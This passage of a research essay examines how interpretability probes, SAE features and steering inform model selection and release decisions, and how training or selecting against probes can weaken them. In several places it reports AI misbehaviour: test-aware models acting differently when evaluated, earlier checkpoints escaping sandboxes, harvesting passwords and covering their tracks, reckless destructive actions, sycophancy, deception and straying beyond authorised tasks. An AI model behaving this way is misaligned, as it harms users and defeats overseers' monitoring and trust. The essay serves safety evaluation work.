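Training on the test may lower the second ratio to 1, which makes the test useless, but it may also raise the first ratio. If training increased the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by discarding failures, which gives 50%. But the developer would need another test to find out whether this had happened.

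### Retraining until the reading is clean

Selection becomes more like training when each round builds on the last. Suppose a developer makes 20 variations of a model, keeps the one with the cleanest probe reading, and repeats the process from that model, for ten rounds in total. Each round can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely as it would be without selection, so ten rounds could make it up to $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, times as likely. The total shift could reach 20.5 nats, compared with at most 4.3 nats for choosing once from 200 independent candidates. These figures are limits, not forecasts, but they show why the number of rounds matters more than the number of candidates.

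The developer may also use the readings to decide what to change. If removing some data lowers the reading, the developer removes more of the same kind, and if a new learning rate raises it, the developer goes back to the old one. This is a slow, manual version of training against the probe. By the tenth round, a low reading may be weak evidence about the model, because the developer kept making changes until the reading was low.

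According to the validation essay, guided search can overfit a test, but in practice this is a much smaller problem than with training. That seems right for a few rounds of broad changes, such as a different data mix, but less convincing for dozens of small adjustments to one model. Repeatedly filtering data with a probe carries the same risk when the same probe is used to rank the examples and judge the result.

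### Probes as training signals

Some researchers train on probes deliberately, and their results show how well readings survive much stronger pressure than selection. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Gemma 3 12B to correct its own factual errors:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checks the factual claims in the model's answers and grades its attempts to retract or correct false ones.
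2. The researchers fit probes that predict these verdicts from the original model's activations.
3. During training, two probes find claims in the model's answers and flag those that are probably false. The model then retracts or corrects each flagged claim.
4. Two other probes grade these attempts, and reinforcement learning uses the grades as part of the reward for about 360 steps.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) than the original model. In this system, the trained model writes 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim, and the probes help choose one. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model on its own, 35 from putting the corrections into the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from fixing the flagged claims themselves. According to Goodfire, inserting corrections from the original model gave about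 25 of those 35 points. A developer comparing only the two sets of weights should therefore expect 10% fewer hallucinations.

After training, the probes chose corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, although this test used only one seed. The training design probably helped. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text, so the trained model could raise its reward only by writing different text. This makes the probes more like an automatic grader of outputs than a measure of the candidate's own state. The result is good evidence that probes can grade text at roughly a ninetieth of the cost of the Gemini judge. It is weaker evidence that a probe on a candidate's own activations would stay reliable if the candidate were trained against it, and Prasad and colleagues note that more training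 could still change the outcome.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma 3 1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then trained the model with DPO, using a probe on its own activations to choose the least toxic reply as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. For comparison, they ran DPO with a classifier that read only the text. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The table shows the results after training, including AUROC for three kinds of probe: those that had guided the training, held-out probes fitted earlier on other data, and probes refitted on the trained model.

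| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training on the probes lowered toxicity and left it easy to detect. Training on the text classifier seems to have hurt the probes' performance more, even though it didn't use them. But the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts and a single seed, so the difference between 11% and 14% could easily be due to chance. Oddly, refitted probes did worse than old ones after classifier training. The new probes may have had too few toxic examples, since a sample of 500 replies from that model would contain only about 55.

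Training against a probe can also remove the signal without removing the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found this with fixed probes. Updating the probes during training gave better results. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Linear probes refitted after training had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, close to their values on the original models.

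This partly answers a worry Neel Nanda (2026) raises in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*. Nanda suspects that regularly retraining the probe makes the method more effective but also more likely to produce models that no probe can read. The new probes could still read these models, at least after short LoRA runs. However, the researchers tested them on ready-made examples of harmful and honest text, so the high AUROC doesn't show that a probe would detect the trained model's own remaining faults.

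A small 2026 experiment with probe-guided DPO has attracted a stronger interpretation than it can support. It trained Qwen3.6-27B for 200 steps, using one probe for hallucination and another for weak reasoning to choose the preferred answers. The original probes' readings hardly changed, while the AUROC of fresh hallucination probes rose from 0.472 to 0.528. One reading is that the model had learned something the original probes could not see. But 0.5 is guessing, and both values are close to it. With 100 examples of each kind, a single AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a rise of 0.056 could easily be chance. The original hallucination probe was also at about 0.50 before training began, so there was no useful signal to lose. The steady rise across eleven checkpoints adds little, since neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and all of them faced the same test examples.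 (The first analysis had returned identical scores for every checkpoint, because the fine-tuned weights had failed to load. Anyone who gets exactly equal readings from different candidates should check for this.)

### Held-out probes, refitting and behavioural tests

The simplest protection against selection is a held-out probe that isn't used to choose data, train models or rank candidates. The developer chooses a candidate with one probe and reports its reading on another. If the chosen candidate looks much better on the first probe than on the second, part of its lead came from selection. The held-out probe becomes a less reliable check each time the developer consults it, so it should be used only on the finalists. Once the developer has changed the training because of its reading, the probe is no longer held out.

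A held-out probe needs different labels or a different kind of training data, not just a different random sample. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes on separate samples of 500 replies, and the average cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.25. But all ten were trained on labels from the same toxicity classifier, so they would share its mistakes. If two probes each miss 10% of faulty candidates, 1% will get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% will when their errors are the same.

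Refitting the probe on each candidate adjusts it to changes in the model. This avoided about half of the loss in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, and Wehner and Fritz conclude that it makes large sets of probes mostly unnecessary. But refitting requires new labels, and a candidate that rarely misbehaves produces few examples of bad behaviour. The developer can use the same labelled texts for every candidate, but this tests how the model processes bad text rather than how it behaves. Refitted probes also have different scales, so a reading of 0.7 on one candidate and 0.6 on another doesn't mean the first is worse. The developer needs to calibrate the probes' outputs on a common set of examples and reset the alarm thresholds.

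A refitted probe can still miss a trait direction that exists in the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes trait directions that researchers could not extract from a model with the standard method but recovered by transferring a direction from a related fine-tuned version. Refitting also can't fix a poor reference point, a problem that Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor had on models that were already misaligned. Nor does refitting replace a check for feature drift.

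Behavioural tests are needed because even an accurate, freshly fitted probe may not track what the model does. In a harder version of the word-pair task, with ten pairs to remember, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51% during reinforcement learning, while the refitted probe showed no trend. In the harmfulness experiments with updated probes, harmful answers became rarer, but the selected models refused outright at most 1% of the time. Many of their answers changed the subject or broke down into disrupted text, because the probe could not define what a good answer should look like. The researchers had chosen these checkpoints by a behavioural score for harm, from those that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on standard benchmarks, but they still had to read the answers to discover the problem.

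Behavioural evidence is also easier to act on. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal readings alone are unlikely to persuade people to take expensive measures, though they can help explain why an action is bad. When a probe signals a problem but the usual questions show nothing wrong, a developer can test the model in the contexts where the probe is most active. If those tests also find nothing, the probe's signal may be a false alarm or the tests may still be missing what triggers the behaviour, and another reading from the same probe can't show which.

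## Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers often release a model with a *system card*, a report on the tests they ran and the risks they found. Several of Anthropic's Claude system cards describe checks that used SAE features, steering and other internal measurements. In the cases they describe, internal evidence mainly affected how much the company trusted its behavioural tests. Capability tests and observed behaviour seem to have counted for more in the release decisions.

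### Two checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares the final model with an early checkpoint from post-training. Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers used one fixed SAE, after checking that it fitted different checkpoints, and ranked its features by how much their average activation rose on several sets of prompts. Some of the prompts were *honeypots*, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong.

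Several of the features whose activations rose most on the misalignment tests were related to fake or fictional content. One responds to false statements and made-up terms, and another to text that looks machine-generated. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise couldn't have come from the model writing that the scenario was a test. The features' activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

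Other changes were reassuring. A feature for harmful, "mystical" AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs both became less active on the honeypots. On a sycophancy test, features for factual explanation became more active, which fits the behavioural finding that the model had become less sycophantic.

The final model behaved perfectly on the honeypots, but it might have only because it recognised them. To test this, the researchers suppressed one at a time 14 directions they suspected represented this recognition. Ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

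| Scenarios | Final model says it is a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so it may be somewhat inflated. Most directions produced rates of 1–5% or zero. But suppressing ten random SAE features caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so damage from steering alone doesn't explain the increase. In longer test conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature led the model to train a classifier on user data marked "do not use", even though it wrote that this broke the rules.

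The early checkpoint is the more useful comparison for a developer choosing between candidates. It occasionally misbehaved on the honeypots without steering, and steering increased its misbehaviour rate by more than it increased the final model's, in some cases to above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. The final checkpoint was therefore better both with and without steering. Anthropic concluded that the improvement during training probably came partly from recognising tests and partly from better behaviour. The internal evidence supported choosing the final checkpoint, but it also showed that the checkpoint's score of zero misbehaviour without steering was too optimistic.

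The steering results have other possible explanations. The researchers set the steering strength by trial and error, and steering may have weakened the model's reasoning. A direction could also combine test recognition with ethical caution, in which case suppressing it would remove both. The early checkpoint may have reacted more strongly because the same steering disrupted it more. Without steering, four of the features only weakly predicted which of its honeypot answers would be misaligned.

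Outputs provided some of the warning, since the final model usually wrote that it was in a test. Goodfire's logit amplification made it do so more often and earlier in its answers. But outputs couldn't show how the model would act if it did not recognise the test, and steering gave at least a rough indication of that.

According to the card, capability tests led the company to deploy the model with ASL-3 protections, the third level of its safety standards. The card's section on internal measurements sets no threshold at which a reading would have stopped the release, but it recommends making such audits a standard part of pre-release testing.

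### Later Claude models

Anthropic also used internal evidence while training Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026. According to *Section 4b* of an independent summary of the system card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and scanned them with SAE features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The summary's *Overview* reports that earlier versions of the model had escaped from sandboxes (restricted test environments), collected passwords and covered their tracks, and that the final version did these things much less. These faults were visible in the model's behaviour, but the internal analysis added a possible cause, which is that representations of positive emotions made the model act with less deliberation.

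Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 despite an unfavourable finding about its internals. It reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its activations indicated awareness that the actions were wrong. The activation evidence makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, so training the model to recognise wrong actions may not help. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview.

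Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Internal evidence has a limited role in the longer argument behind these ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case against severe hidden misalignment on four things: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training that the current models received, and the alignment assessment. Internal measurements belong mainly to the alignment assessment. The report also lists a limitation, which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

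METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of that report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capability keeps the risk low, then the conclusion that risk is low does not yet depend much on evidence about alignment, whether internal or behavioural. It will depend more on that evidence when models become capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.

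People outside the company can rarely check the internal evidence. For its capability review of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of the model through the API and had some information from Anthropic. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, argues that outside testers need access to activations, partly so that they can repeat steering tests like those on Mythos Preview.

None of these documents describes a candidate that Anthropic rejected on internal evidence alone. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because companies publish system cards for the models they release, and a candidate that failed an internal check would usually leave no public record. Even for released models, it's hard to tell how much each piece of evidence counted. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the risk ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company collects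 a lot of data and then makes a judgement, though usually a good one.

### Two OpenAI decisions

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. According to the company's account, the update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release evaluations did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

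Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

The reported reasons for both decisions are behavioural. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had tests for the relevant faults and acted on the results. With GPT-4o, it had no test for sycophancy. An internal comparison might have shown the change, since features related to sycophancy did shift between the two Sonnet 4.5 checkpoints, but the researchers who found that shift were already looking at a sycophancy test. A few dozen sycophancy questions, or a diffing agent, would have been a simpler way to catch the fault.

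The testers' remarks gave OpenAI a vague warning before the release, but the favourable test results outweighed it. Those results could easily have outweighed a list of changed SAE features too, unless the company had decided beforehand what kind of change would delay a release.

### Why evaluation awareness is a reason to look inside

The best argument for internal evidence in release decisions is evaluation awareness. Asking more questions of the same kind can't expose it, and reading the model's answers doesn't always reveal it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

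The two figures don't necessarily describe the same situations. A model can often classify a scenario correctly when asked, even if it hadn't considered the question on its own. In a separate study of research sabotage, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the study's scenarios from real use when prompted. This shows that the scenarios contain recognisable clues, but not that the clues affected the models' behaviour.

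Newer models seem to consider, without prompting, whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

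When a model suspects a test this often, a developer can't just compare the runs in which it did with those in which it didn't, because hardly any of the second kind remain. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers studied the natural link between features and misbehaviour on the early checkpoint because the final one produced too few answers that did not mention a test. Steering can create the missing cases artificially.

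Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2 are lower but measure something more specific. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), describes the method. A model with interpretability tools examines the activations from each test conversation, and a judge scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

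These percentages don't show whether the awareness made the choices better or worse. According to cheema, the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A model could take the possibility of a test into account and still act as it would in real use. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

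### What the probes detect

Probes can distinguish tests from real use in many models. In an early study, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could separate the two in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, so the model may already represent these tests as artificial.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, extended this to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the situation as real use or as an evaluation. They tested it on 100 ordinary chat prompts and 100 from the honesty test MASK, and repeated this with ten random samples. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, but at some other layers it was close to chance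 or below it.

The team also followed OLMo 3 through its training stages. The base models already separated tests from real use. The separation became clearer after SFT and stayed about the same through DPO and reasoning training. The probe directions from these later stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. A developer could therefore use one probe for all the later checkpoints but would need another for the base model.

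The probes' readings had little relation to the models' written answers. A judge found hints of evaluation awareness in at most 6.1% of any model's answers to the MASK prompts. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's reading and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19 in size, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. With so few answers scoring above zero, even a real connection would be hard to detect. Steering towards the "evaluation" side did raise the judge's average score, by up to 0.7 points in the smaller OLMo 3 reasoning model and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 3.

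Part of what looks like evaluation awareness may be sensitivity to format. Benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages differ in length, topic and style. Heidari and colleagues matched these features within the pairs that defined the probe, but not in the prompts they used to test it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On a set of prompts that separated format from purpose, the best result was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

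The internal signal was more robust to rewording than the model's answers were. When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of questions about oversight, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at classifying them fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe fitted to the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the rewording disrupted the model's answers and left its internal representation intact. However, a probe that relied on the questions' subject matter would also have scored well, because the rewording kept their meaning.

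### Whether the signal affects behaviour

A developer who steers a single layer and sees no change can't conclude that evaluation awareness doesn't matter. In the same study, steering one layer hardly affected how well three models told tests from real use, changing AUROC by at most 0.017. When the researchers steered three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell by up to 0.123, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded changed by 7.5 percentage points (15 of 200 requests). Steering in random directions had neither effect.

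Surprisingly, Llama 3.1 8B became safer when steered towards real use and less safe when steered towards evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite. Developers therefore have to measure the effect for each model rather than assume that recognising a test always improves a model's score.

Changing the prompt also gave mixed results. Across 35 models, telling the model that the situation was real lowered average compliance with harmful requests by 5.8 points, and telling it that a grader would assess the answer lowered it by 4.8 points. Both statements may simply have made the models more careful. If so, the results are weak evidence about how behavior differs between tests and real use.

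The measures also ranked the models differently on evaluation awareness. A model's skill at classifying conversations was almost unrelated to how well a probe could read the distinction from its activations (rank correlation −0.11). Only one of 15 such comparisons between measures was statistically significant. The models that were best at recognising tests were the least affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed. A developer choosing between candidates could easily get a different ranking depending on which measure they used.

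### Comparing two candidates

Suppose two candidates each complete 500 honeypots without misbehaving, and an accurate probe shows that candidate A takes 40% of the scenarios for tests and candidate B takes 96%. If both models always behave well when they recognise a test, only the remaining runs say anything about real use. With $n$ runs, no misbehaviour and a share $a$ taken for tests, the upper limit of the misbehaviour rate in the unrecognised cases, with 95% confidence, is

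$$1 - 0.05^{\,1/(n(1-a))} .$$

For A, 300 runs remain and the limit is 1%. For B, only 20 remain and the limit is 14%. The same perfect score is therefore much weaker evidence for B. (The numbers are invented, and no existing probe is accurate enough to count recognised tests this precisely.)

The reading doesn't show that B is the worse model. B might also behave well in real use, and A might misbehave in situations that the honeypots don't cover. A lower probe AUROC isn't enough reason to prefer a candidate either, because AUROC doesn't measure how often the model expects a test or what it does when it expects one.

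The developer could compare the candidates' behaviour by suppressing the same directions in both, as the Sonnet 4.5 researchers did, and counting misaligned actions. The developer would need to test several layers and strengths, steer with random directions as a control, and check that each model still reasons properly. If B then misbehaves far more often than A, and random steering doesn't have this effect, B's clean score probably depended on recognising the tests. If neither model's behaviour changes, the steering may have been too weak.

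The developer could also use the probe to improve the test. They could rewrite the scenarios until the probe no longer classifies them as tests from either candidate's activations, confirm this with a held-out probe, and then compare the models' behaviour as usual. This avoids the side effects of steering, but it still depends on the probes detecting more than format. Otherwise, a rewrite could change a scenario's style enough that both probes miss the test while the model still recognises it.
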